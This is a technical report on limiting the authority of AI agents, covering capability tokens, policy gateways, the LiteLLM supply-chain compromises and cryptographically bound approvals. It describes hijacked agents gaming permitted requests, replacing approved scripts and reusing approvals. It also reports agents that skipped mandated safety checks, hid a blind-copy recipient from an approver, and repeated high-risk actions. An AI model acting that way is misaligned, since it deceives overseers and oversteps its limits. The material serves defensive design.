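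Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic tools could find such flaws. They used STRIDE, a standard checklist of threat types, to sort the weaknesses into five categories. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns. They based these on the 229 advisories from before April and tested them on the 217 later ones. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7 to 66.8 per cent, and CodeQL's from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, a single reviewer judged only 6 of 50 sampled warnings to be correct.

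Shared privileges make each flaw more damaging. A bug in the parser of the shop's agent might let an attacker submit requests to the gateway, while the same bug in OpenClaw could give the attacker the user's files and passwords. The counts don't show that shared privileges caused the flaws, most of which are ordinary bugs. They also don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than other agents, since a popular project has more people looking for flaws.

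### Tokens without which a tool cannot state a call

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter harness, developed at Amazon and written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. A person gives the first agent a grant, which lists what it may do. At start-up, L3M creates a capability token for each authority in the grant, and every operation that touches files, the network or another process requires the matching token as an argument. The network token, for instance, lists the permitted hosts, and only one module of the code can create it. A tool without that token cannot include a network call, because code that omits a required argument does not compile.

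These tokens closely resemble the unforgeable tickets that Hardy recommended after the Tymshare accident. L3M also shows the model only the tools that its tokens cover. Eisenach and colleagues assume that prompt injection succeeds and that the model follows any planted instructions. Those instructions can change what the model requests, but they cannot add a token.

The same limits apply when an agent starts helpers. Chen and colleagues found that Codex gives each helper the full authority of the main agent. In L3M, the parent agent requests a grant for its child, and the harness refuses the request if any part of it exceeds the parent's grant. The parent also lends the child part of its budget of model calls.

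The shop could use this to read suspicious logs. A small program would give the log to a helper with an empty grant, ask whether it shows a database fault, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Text in the log could hijack the helper, but the helper has no authority to misuse. Its answer could still be wrong, but can carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence per question, provided the helper's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

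Lean's proofs cover individual checks in the code that runs:

| Guarantee | What Eisenach and colleagues proved | What they assume or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens match the grant | Start-up creates a token only for an authority that the grant confers | The build process is supposed to stop code from forging tokens, but no proof covers this |
| Authority narrows | A child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | A person can widen a grant later, outside the proved bound |
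| Files stay within bounds | The text of a file path cannot lead out of the agent's folders | Links that redirect one path to another need a separate check at run time |
| Budgets are limited | One round of loans cannot exceed what the parent has | Later loans and repayments |

A descendant's grant can exceed the first agent's, because each child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the code repository, which the parent's grant does not list. The proved limit for a whole family of agents therefore adds those branches at each generation. There is an argument, but no proof, that the separate checks combine to make the whole system safe. The safety claim also relies on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs working correctly, and it does not cover an agent with an unsandboxed shell.

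L3M's strictness reduces how much work the agent completes. On 37 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each, L3M scored 27.0 per cent without a shell and 41.7 per cent with a shell and no review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 59.5 per cent with the same model and its permission checks off. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their harness, which they have not yet tuned.

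### Permitted requests that add up to harm

A hijacked model in L3M can still do anything its grant allows, and the shop's agent can still make any request that the gateway's rules accept. Suppose the shop has forty servers that each allow 200 database connections, 8,000 in all. The gateway still accepts any limit between 50 and 400. A hijacked agent requests a limit of 50 on each server in turn. Every request satisfies the rule, but the total falls to 2,000 and the checkout fails at the next busy hour. A rule setting a minimum total would prevent this, but the gateway can apply it only if it keeps track of earlier requests.

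Combinations of different powers can be just as dangerous. For example, an agent that can both read and send data could leak the shop's database password. OpenAI therefore recommends testing powers together as well as separately.

A single permitted request can also be wrong because of what happened before it. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because the situation resembled an earlier one when shutting down had been safe. The agent had the authority to shut down the machines, and no approval rule covered the route it used.

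Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured how often permitted steps combine into a violation. One rule they tested required an agent's disclosures, individually and in total, to stay within what the user had agreed to. A live agent broke this rule through a combination of individually permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions matched the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that checked the actions in combination eliminated the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of violation in a separate offline audit, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

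Even a guard that sees a whole run cannot detect some violations. Pandey and colleagues use the example of an assistant that arranges a meeting and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free times in two different weeks, but Tuesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers Wednesday in the first week and Friday in the second, either offer is harmless alone, but comparing the two shows that the private reason affected what the assistant disclosed.

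The rule that the assistant broke compares two runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other ordinary inputs, hi is the private context, and D keeps only the part of that context the assistant may use, the free and busy times. The disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy. A single run always satisfies the rule, because comparing it with itself gives the same result on both sides. A guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run under this rule, however good its judgement, so it misses every violation. Nine language models approved almost every action when shown one at a time, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together.

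None of the six guardrail products that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Even a guard that did would get only statistical evidence, because a model's choices are partly random. A guard could instead block every disclosure once the assistant has read a private reason, but that would also block many legitimate offers. In this example, it is simpler to limit the data. If the calendar service gives the assistant only the free and busy times, the assistant's offers can't depend on the reasons.

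## The gateway: ruling on requests, and what its compromise exposes

Limits on the agent restrict what it can ask for, but in a divided system the gateway must still refuse the bad requests that remain. Debnath's reference implementation for InfoQ is short enough for us to compare the printed code with the principle it illustrates.

In the example, a company manages its servers with OpenTofu, which reads files describing the servers the company wants and changes the real ones to match. An OpenTofu plan is a saved list of intended changes, such as creating one server and deleting another.

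### From a request to a job

A request begins with the agent's call to `apply_infra`, which gives a plan's path, its hash and the target environment (development, staging or production).

After the schema check, the gateway adds the agent's name from the credential and the time from its own clock to the request. It then sends the request to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a separate program that allows or denies requests based on written rules. If OPA denies the request, the gateway returns HTTP error 403 (forbidden). If OPA allows it, the gateway puts a job on a queue. A runner later picks up the job, carries it out and deletes the temporary workspace it created.

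Debnath wants OPA to answer within 100 milliseconds, because slow checks tempt people to contact the servers directly.

### Four rules in a file

Policy as code means keeping authorisation rules in a file that a program evaluates. Engineers can change the rules without reinstalling the gateway, and can review, test and undo those changes like any other code. But anyone who can edit the file can change what agents are allowed to do. Debnath's repository keeps the rules beside the gateway's code, the runner's code and the infrastructure files. A company that copies this layout should restrict edit access to each folder separately. Otherwise, an agent allowed to edit the infrastructure files might also be able to edit its own permissions.

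The policy refuses everything by default and allows a request only if it satisfies all four rules:

| Rule | What the policy requires | Who supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Role | `sre-bot` may change any environment, `deploy-bot` only development and staging | The gateway supplies the agent's name, the agent supplies the environment |
| Registered plan | The plan's hash is on a list of registered hashes | The agent |
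| No destroy plans | The plan's path does not end in `-destroy.plan` | The agent |
| Change window | The time is between 9:00 and 17:00, Monday to Friday | The gateway |

Suppose the online shop's engineers have registered a plan, `infra/checkout.plan`, that adds a server for the checkout page. At 10:30 in New York on a Tuesday, `sre-bot` asks to apply it to production and gives the correct hash. The role table lists production for `sre-bot`, the hash is on the list, the path has a harmless ending and the time is within the window. OPA allows the request, and the gateway queues the job.

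A minute later `deploy-bot` sends the same request. It satisfies three of the rules, but the role table has no production entry for `deploy-bot`, so the gateway denies it by default. The agent receives the message "Policy denied", and no job exists for a runner to pick up.

That message is the same whichever rule failed, so it gives an attacker little help, but an honest agent can't tell why its request was refused. Debnath suggests keeping refusals at or below 2 per cent of requests, arguing that a higher rate often points to coarse rules or a badly designed tool. I would treat that target with care, because a hijacked agent also produces refusals, and loosening the rules would then be the wrong response.

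### Where the printed code departs from the principle

`deploy-bot` can get its refused request approved by resending it with "staging" in place of "production". The request then satisfies all four rules, because the printed code never checks which environment the plan actually affects. Although the agent cannot fake its name, the role rule also relies on an environment label that the agent can choose freely.

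The hash rule has a similar weakness. Debnath describes the gateway as computing the hash itself, but the printed code copies it from the agent's arguments. The policy checks the hash against one rule and the path against another, but never checks that they belong to the same file. An agent could send the hash of a harmless registered plan with the path of a different plan, and both checks would pass.

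The rule against destroy plans checks only the file name, so a plan called `tidy-up.plan` could delete every server the shop has and still pass. Ordinary plans can delete things too, since OpenTofu removes a server when someone takes it out of the configuration files. OpenTofu can print a plan as structured data that lists each creation, update and deletion, so a better rule would count the deletions.

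The same simple repair would close all three gaps. The agent would send only the number of a registered plan, and the gateway would look up the file, the hash, the environment and the list of deletions in its own records rather than take them from the agent.

A bigger problem is that the printed runner ignores the plan. Whatever the gateway approved, the runner applies the configuration in a fixed folder called `infra`. It gives OpenTofu no saved plan, so OpenTofu works out new changes from the folder's current contents and makes them without asking for confirmation. If a colleague has edited the folder since the approval, those edits are applied too.

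The time zones are also inconsistent. Debnath gives the change window as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code reads the hour in New York and the weekday in the gateway server's local zone. In December the coded window runs from 14:00 to 22:00 UTC, overlapping the described one by only three hours. If the server's clock were set to Tokyo time, the policy would also allow a change at 11:00 on a Sunday in New York, because it would already be Monday in Tokyo. This is as much an argument for policy as code as a criticism of it, because submitting one test request at 10:00 UTC on a Tuesday would have revealed the mistake, and a rule in a staff handbook cannot be tested that way.

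Debnath presents the code as a demonstration and acknowledges several of its limits. He concedes that nothing cryptographically ties the approved hash to what the runner executes, and recommends a catalogue of signed plans for larger organisations. These gaps therefore don't count against the design, but they show that a system can have an agent, a gateway and a runner in the right places, and refuse obviously bad requests, while the approval has almost no connection to the change that follows.

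### If someone takes over the gateway

OPA's refusals take effect only because the gateway's code enforces them. An attacker who controls the gateway can skip the OPA check and queue a job at any hour, under any agent's name.

The flaw in Debnath's runner limits what this attacker could achieve. Because the runner applies the same folder every time, an attacker who controls the gateway can choose only when that happens. If an engineer changed only the runner, so that it applied the plan named in the job, the attacker could also choose the plan, including one that deletes the production servers. The repair would let a genuine approval determine which plan is applied, but it would also make a compromised gateway more dangerous, so the runner needs its own way to check approvals.

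The check could use a digital signature. The engineer's device, or a separate approval service, signs each approval with a private key that never reaches the gateway. The gateway only carries the message, and the runner verifies the signature before it does anything. The signature must cover the exact change that will run.

The table compares three designs, assuming that an attacker has full control of the gateway:

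| What the attacker wants to do | Gateway holds the server logins | Gateway holds no logins, runners trust its queue | Gateway holds no logins, runners verify approvals signed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a login and use it from another machine | Yes | No | No |
| Order a change that needs an engineer's approval | Yes | Yes | Only if the engineer signs it |
| Order a change that the rules allow automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes, within any limits the runner enforces |
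| Read every request, and block or delay it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsify the gateway's log | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the runner and the approval service can keep their own |

Removing the server passwords from the gateway helps mainly after the attack, because the attacker has none left to use once the shop has regained control of the gateway. If the runners obey the queue, removing the passwords makes little difference during the attack. A security review that checks only where the passwords are would miss this.

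Automatic approvals are harder to protect, because no engineer signs them. OPA could sign its own decisions, but it would still depend on the gateway for the agent's name and the time. A compromised gateway could falsely report that `sre-bot` is asking during office hours, and OPA would sign. To prevent this, the agent could sign its request with its own key, and OPA could read the time from its own clock. The runner can also enforce a few limits regardless of who approved the job. If the shop's runner refuses any connection limit outside 50 to 400, a compromised gateway can make the checkout slow but cannot set the limit to zero.

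An attacker who controls the gateway can still stop all automated changes. Most companies would therefore keep an emergency account that works without the gateway, and that account is another route to every server.

### Model gateways hold keys by design

Public evidence about attacks on gateways comes mostly from model gateways, the services that route calls to language models. The best documented is LiteLLM, an open-source product that offers more than 100 providers through a single interface. Organisations use it to manage their keys centrally, enforce budgets, filter content and monitor use, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report by the cloud-security company Wiz. Wiz finds it in about a third of the cloud environments in its data.

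Debnath's gateway needs no login for the server to rule on a request. A model gateway has to attach the provider's key to each call it forwards, so it must hold keys or be able to obtain them. It also processes every prompt and reply, which may contain customer records or source code.

One product can do both jobs. LiteLLM can connect models to a company's internal tools, and it advertises one control plane for its agent, model and tool gateways. If one of those tools can query a database, an attacker who takes over the model gateway may be able to query it too.

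None of the LiteLLM cases involved a gateway built like Debnath's, and the two largest involved how LiteLLM publishes its software. They are still relevant to the division of authority. Wu and colleagues ask whether another party can change a checkpoint's rules, and the publisher of its software can do so in the next release. If a company installs updates automatically, its list of parties that can act alone should include the publisher and anyone who steals the publisher's credentials.

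### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

On 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the uploads to an exposed API token and a compromised copy of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws.

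Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the compromise of LiteLLM to Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated build process, as thousands of other projects do. In late February someone stole a credential from the Trivy project. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to plant malicious code in Trivy's releases. A scanner needs to read almost everything in the environment it checks, so the altered version could collect secrets from the projects that used it. One of those secrets allowed the attackers to publish LiteLLM releases.

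According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly. The source code on GitHub was intact, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Customers who used the official container image (the program packaged with everything it needs) were unaffected because that image specified exact versions of its components.

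LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says about three hours. But LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check for infection. A bug in the malware shortened the attack by crashing machines, which led people to look for the cause. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, which is an estimate of exposure rather than a count of break-ins.

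LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process in line with this report's principle. It put testing and publishing in separate repositories, so that an attacker who reached the tests would find it harder to reach the release credentials. It ran security scans in isolated environments. It also stopped using long-lived credentials to publish to PyPI, which removed the kind of token the attackers had stolen.

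### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

Seven months later LiteLLM published malware again, and this time the attacker used the new release process. LiteLLM said "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to its LiteLLM Agent Platform. In this experimental system, AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

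On 10 October, about four and a half months later, an attacker used that key to enter the agent platform and found a GitHub token. The agents only needed enough access to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. Nobody had narrowed its permissions, so the attacker had an owner's access to every repository. The attacker used that access to collect the secrets available to the company's automated builds, including similar tokens belonging to two engineers.

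The attacker first tried to change the release repository through an ordinary proposal, but failed because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction, which was more conspicuous but worked.

The one remaining barrier was the release process, which normally needed an engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could start one and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

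Jensen and Wang point out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have removed it with the owner's token. They think the attacker used separate identities to look less suspicious in the logs. A release was supposed to need two parties, but anyone with the master key could publish LiteLLM alone, because the key gave access to the agent platform, the platform held the owner's token, and the owner could change the release rules.

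If the token had only allowed proposing changes, the attacker could not have got past the review that had already rejected the first attempt. The approval rules were sound, but the attacker could get around them because the agent system had far more authority than its job required.

The signature did not protect users either, because it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the package. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, which a thief could copy, but that change would not help against an attacker who can control what the pipeline builds.

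The malicious package went up at 11:40 UTC. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and froze the PyPI release by 13:23, but the container images stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller, since automated builds can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

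### Gateways that anyone could enter

Attackers don't always need to compromise the publisher. In February, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Of these, 294 (9.6 per cent) accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) adds that 191 of the 294 had no key set and would have accepted any key. The other 103 still used the example key, which the guide tells operators to replace before any real use.

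An administrator can read every provider key on the server, so anyone who tried the example on one of those gateways could read its owner's keys. The percentage is old and applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, whose operators may be less careful than average. Wiz found more than 85,000 gateways in a second scan in August, but most appeared to be test systems or decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers, so the two scans are not comparable.

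Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about the severity of a flaw, since fixed, that let an administrator run code with full control inside the gateway's container. Wiz, which reported the flaw, treated it as serious. LiteLLM scored it 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a highly privileged account. That reasoning is fair for a company with one careful administrator and a secret key, but not for the 294 gateways in the scan, where anyone on the internet had administrator access. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on such setup mistakes, so operators are responsible for them.

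Attackers already target systems of this kind. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intrusions that Microsoft investigated at a LiteLLM gateway, a deployment of RAGFlow (which lets models answer questions from a company's documents) and one of Kestra (which runs automated workflows). The attackers got in by different routes but wanted much the same things, namely credentials, lasting access and computing power they could turn into money. Three investigations can't establish how common such attacks are, but they suggest that attackers have noticed how much these systems can access.

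### One place to check and one place to attack

A central gateway lets a company write a rule once and apply it to every agent. Without one, a company with ten agents has ten sets of permissions to maintain and ten logs to search after an accident. Debnath found that agents in his experiments easily got around written guidelines and access reviews, but not the gateway's controls, because the agents had no direct route to the infrastructure. The reasoning is sound, although his evidence is from a small local system he built himself.

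The case against it depends on what the gateway holds. Suppose ten agents each keep one provider key, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The company should expect to lose half a key a year on average. If it moves all ten keys to a model gateway that also has a 5 per cent chance of compromise, the average loss is still half a key a year, but the pattern of losses is very different:

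| | Ten separate keys | Ten keys in one model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of keys lost per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of losing at least one key | About 40 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance of losing all ten | About one in ten trillion | 5 per cent |

With a central gateway, a company would lose keys in fewer years, but it would lose all of them at once. Real figures would differ, some in the gateway's favour and some against it. One security team can protect a single server better than ten development teams can protect ten, but a server with ten keys attracts more effort from attackers. If all ten agents run the same software, the chance of losing ten separate keys is also higher than the tiny chance given above. A company that could survive losing any one key but not all of them at once should want the gateway to protect keys considerably better than the agents it replaces.

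Logging involves a similar trade-off, because a central log helps investigators but can become another store of secrets. LiteLLM reported in March that, with some custom content filters, its gateway had written users' credentials into its logs in readable form. Anyone with access to the monitoring system that received those logs could have read the credentials. Engineers can mask credentials before logging them, but the masking code can fail too. In August LiteLLM began passing its records of failed model calls through an existing masking function, which copied the records so that they roughly doubled in size with each retry. When a provider kept failing and a supporting database was unreachable, one customer's gateways ran out of memory, and thousands of requests failed over three days in September.

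Companies can keep much of the benefit and reduce the risk by limiting what each gateway can reach. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends restricting provider keys, cloud roles and tool permissions, separating AI systems from sensitive infrastructure, and controlling outbound traffic. The shop could also set a spending limit on each provider key and run separate model gateways for its public chatbot and its deployment agent, so that an intruder in the chatbot's gateway would find nothing belonging to the deployment agent.

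A gateway that only rules on actions can be central without holding any keys. The shop would keep a single set of rules and a single queue, and its runners would verify approvals that the gateway cannot forge. The shop would also copy each decision to storage where the gateway can add records but not change or delete them, so that anyone who takes over the gateway cannot erase the record of its earlier approvals.

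## The approval: tying a decision to exactly what will run

A runner can check an engineer's approval only if the approval identifies one particular change. Suppose the shop's engineer approves a file at 10:30, but the runner is busy and applies it at 10:50. A colleague, or the agent itself, could edit the file in between, and the runner would apply a version that the engineer never read. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". If the approval has no expiry date, someone could also present it again next month, when the same change might take the checkout down.

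Many toolkits for building agents leave this gap open by default. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten of them and could measure whether an approval applies to one exact action in eight. Three passed. In four, another program that resumes or extends a paused run could change the action after a person had approved it. The eighth prevented this, but anyone able to edit its stored sessions could still replace the action. LangGraph, for example, executes whatever arguments are in the saved run when it resumes. By the auditors' reading, none of the ten produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. These results describe default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

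### Building an approval

A sound approval relies on two cryptographic tools. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* defines a hash function as one that turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, such that finding two different files with the same value is infeasible. The second tool is a digital signature, a value that the signer computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *digital signature* notes that a signature does not keep the message secret.

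With these tools, the shop's approval could work as follows:

1. The agent submits a file. The gateway copies it to storage that the agent cannot write to, and computes the hash from that copy instead of accepting a hash from the agent.
2. The gateway applies its rules. If the change needs an engineer, it passes the request to a separate approval service.
3. The approval service computes the hash again and shows the engineer the change. If the engineer agrees, the engineer's phone signs the approval with a private key that never leaves the phone.
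4. The runner copies the file into its own workspace and computes the hash of that copy. It compares the result with the approval, verifies the signature, and checks the requester, the target and the time.
5. The runner marks the approval as used, and only then applies the copy it has just hashed. If it fetched the file again at this point, the gap would reopen.

The approval itself has five parts:

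| Part | The shop's example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The hash of the submitted file | Applying an edited file |
| Requester | `sre-bot`, working for the engineer who opened the ticket | Another agent using the approval |
| Target | The checkout service in production | Applying the file somewhere else |
| Expiry | 11:00 today | Using the approval next month |
| One-time number | A long random number | Using the approval twice before 11:00 |

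The signature has to cover all five parts together, or an attacker could attach a new expiry time to an old hash. The signed format must also keep the parts distinct. If a program joined them end to end, "12" followed by "3" would look the same as "1" followed by "23", and one signature would be valid for two different approvals. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this in their design by giving each part a label.

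### One changed character

Suppose the shop has four checkout servers, and the engineer approves a file containing the line `servers = 5`. Before the runner starts, a hijacked agent gets into the storage and changes the 5 to a 0, which would remove every checkout server. Only one character has changed, but the file's hash is completely different. For example, with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, and the hash of a file containing only 0 begins 5feceb66.

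The runner computes the new hash, finds that it doesn't match the approval, and stops without applying anything. The agent could write the new hash into the approval, but the signature would then fail, and the agent can't sign it again without the engineer's key. It would have to ask for a new approval, and the engineer would see the zero.

The runner can reject the file without assessing whether zero servers would be a disaster. It would also reject the file if a colleague had corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. This makes the check reliable, but every small correction needs another approval.

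### Which files to hash

A hash protects only the files it covers, and a deployment usually reads several. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined the history of 20 public code repositories. In each, a reviewer might be asked to approve one file, but the resulting job also reads others. Developers made 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered something the job reads, and 296 of them (54.6 per cent) left the file up for approval unchanged. These were ordinary edits with no attacker involved. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6 per cent, which is still far too high to rely on checking one file.

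In one of these repositories, a program decides whether a change is allowed, and it reads the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from a separate settings file. On a local copy, Hossen changed that number from 1 to 0, which removed the requirement for human approval. A check on the program file alone accepted the edit because that file had not changed, while a check on both files refused it. An approval that covered only the program file would therefore have let the edit through.

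The simplest remedy is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository and run exactly that snapshot. This works well for a single deployment, but a standing approval, such as permission to run the same deployment command for the next month, would end at the next edit to any file, however irrelevant. For standing approvals, Hossen recommends hashing only the files that the job reads. In the 20 repositories, an approval tied to those files would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten. Where a tool loads everything in a folder, the hash must also cover the list of file names so that the check detects added files.

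The agent is a poor choice for deciding which files belong on the list. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records covering several files. The agents calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records but chose the files inconsistently. In 16 runs on one deployment with Terraform, the program OpenTofu descends from, they chose five different sets. Two of the records had the same form as the good ones but covered none of the Terraform files, so a runner relying on either would have accepted any change to the infrastructure.

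It is better to take the list from the deployment tool or from a reviewed list in the repository. A saved Terraform plan already contains the configuration it was computed from, so the runner can hash and apply that one file. The runner in the InfoQ example ignores the saved plan and so loses this advantage. Files outside the repository need separate protection. If an approved script installs the newest version of a library, it may run code that did not exist when the engineer signed.

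### What the engineer sees

An engineer can't tell from a hash what a change does, so a program has to describe the change in words. If the agent writes that description, the engineer is approving the agent's account, which may not match the change. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent whose task was to email a report to the user's boss. The agent blind-copied the report to another address and left that out of its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the request. When the gateway generated the description from the actual email instead, all 15 refused.

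In a larger test on the same models, descriptions generated by the gateway raised the share of attacks caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so these results do not measure how people would behave.

Kodathala and colleagues still let the agent explain itself, but in a separate box marked as untrusted. They acknowledge a gap in their design: the phone signs what the approval page sends without displaying it, so whoever controls that page can show one change and obtain a signature for another. In their system the gateway serves the page, and they assume the gateway can be trusted. The shop also wants protection from a compromised gateway, so its approval page should come from a separate service.

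### What each component can still do alone

The approval places different limits on the three components:

| Component the attacker controls | What the approval prevents | What the attacker can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Editing a file after approval, reusing an approval, approving its own request | Ask for anything, give misleading reasons, and make changes that the rules allow automatically |
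| Gateway | Ordering a change that needs an engineer's signature | Block or delay requests, and order changes that the rules allow automatically |
| Runner | Very little, because the runner does the checking | Anything its credential permits until the credential expires |

The approval gives the least protection against the runner, because a compromised runner can skip the checks. To limit a compromised runner, another party has to check the approval before the runner gets access. Kodathala and colleagues offer a mode in which the gateway issues a short-lived token that names the approved action. The system receiving the action verifies the token and accepts it only once. Many databases can't do this, but the credential service described earlier could do it for them.

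### Using an approval only once

Refusing a used number doesn't always prevent a repeated action, because an agent can ask for a new number. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user confirms a transfer of $500 and the system issues a single-use token. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent concludes that the transfer may have failed and asks again. A system that tracks only tokens records the first as used and issues another, so the user pays $1,000 on one confirmation.

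Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat themselves like this, using three families of models and 282 high-risk actions. They deliberately left the outcome of each action uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of cases:

| What went wrong | Runs in which the agent asked again |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58 per cent |
| The action timed out | 46 per cent |
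| The result was ambiguous | 31 per cent |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24 per cent |

These figures describe agents after a failure, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But the agents behaved this way without being attacked, as a conscientious worker might after getting no reply.

The remedy is to keep a permanent record of the user's decision and count every token against it. When the agent asks again, the system finds the existing record and issues nothing new. Xu and colleagues built two versions, one that gives the agent a signed token and one that keeps everything on a server, and both protected equally well. The protection comes from the permanent record, so a company cannot get it just by choosing a better token.

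If the runner marks an approval as used and then crashes, nobody knows whether the change happened. Marking the approval afterwards would be worse, because a crash between the change and the mark would leave the approval ready for use again. Xu and colleagues add a middle state, "prepared". The runner records this state and a fixed key before acting, then sends the key with the action. After a crash, it tries again with the same key. For a payment, a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying twice. If the bank ignores such keys, the record can limit how many actions the system starts but not how many payments result.

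### Defects that appeared only under attack

These rules are simple, but it is easy to implement them badly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system that Jing, an independent researcher, built with a policy gate, an executor (the runner, in our terms) and an auditor. Jing then attacked the system and found four defects that no design review had caught.

The first version hashed only the agent's stated intent, a structured record of the operation and the files involved. An agent could get approval to run a script, replace its contents and run the new version under the old approval, because the stated intent had not changed. Jing tried seven variants of this attack with a decoy file in place, and two deleted the decoy. After Jing made the system hash the script's bytes, none of the seven ran.

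Adding a check of the bytes just before execution raised the number of attacks blocked from 19 to 28 (61.3 to 90.3 per cent) in the 31 test cases that tampered with files or approvals after the decision. The check made no difference to attacks that disguised a harmful command so that the gate approved it, because the approved bytes were the bytes that ran.

Another defect allowed approvals to be reused. The system blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to replay an old approval until Jing made approvals single-use, after which it blocked all of them. The executor now records each use itself, because a failure in another component could otherwise leave a used approval valid. The logged decision looked correct, so the defect became visible only when Jing presented a used approval a second time.

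A third defect made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of request to fail every time. The system treated each failure as a refusal, so the refusal rate made a partly broken gate look strict. These findings come from one person testing their own system on one Windows computer, so other systems will have different defects. They are still a strong reason to attack a finished approval system with real files instead of relying on the design documents.

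### Write, gate, execute

Approvals matter most where an agent writes code that a machine will later run. In L3M, Amazon's strict harness, one party writes the bytes, a gate approves them by hash, and another party runs them. No party may both write and run bytes. Eisenach and colleagues borrow this idea from an operating system protection that lets a program write to a piece of memory or execute it, but not both.

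The simplest case is a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a person can approve it, using a command that L3M calls "bless". The command hashes the Makefile, any files it includes and any scripts it calls, and stores the result where no agent session can write. If any of these files changes, L3M will not run the Makefile until a person approves it again. The model also cannot add its own arguments. The approval covers how the build works but not the source code it compiles, which the agent can still change.

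The compiled program therefore needs its own gate, and Eisenach and colleagues describe how to provide one using two agents. A builder agent first downloads the public libraries it needs, while it has network access but cannot see the private source code. It then compiles the source without network access, and it has no authority to run the finished program. The parent agent passes the program's hash to a runner agent, which can run the program but cannot change it, has no network access, and can write only to a fresh output folder.

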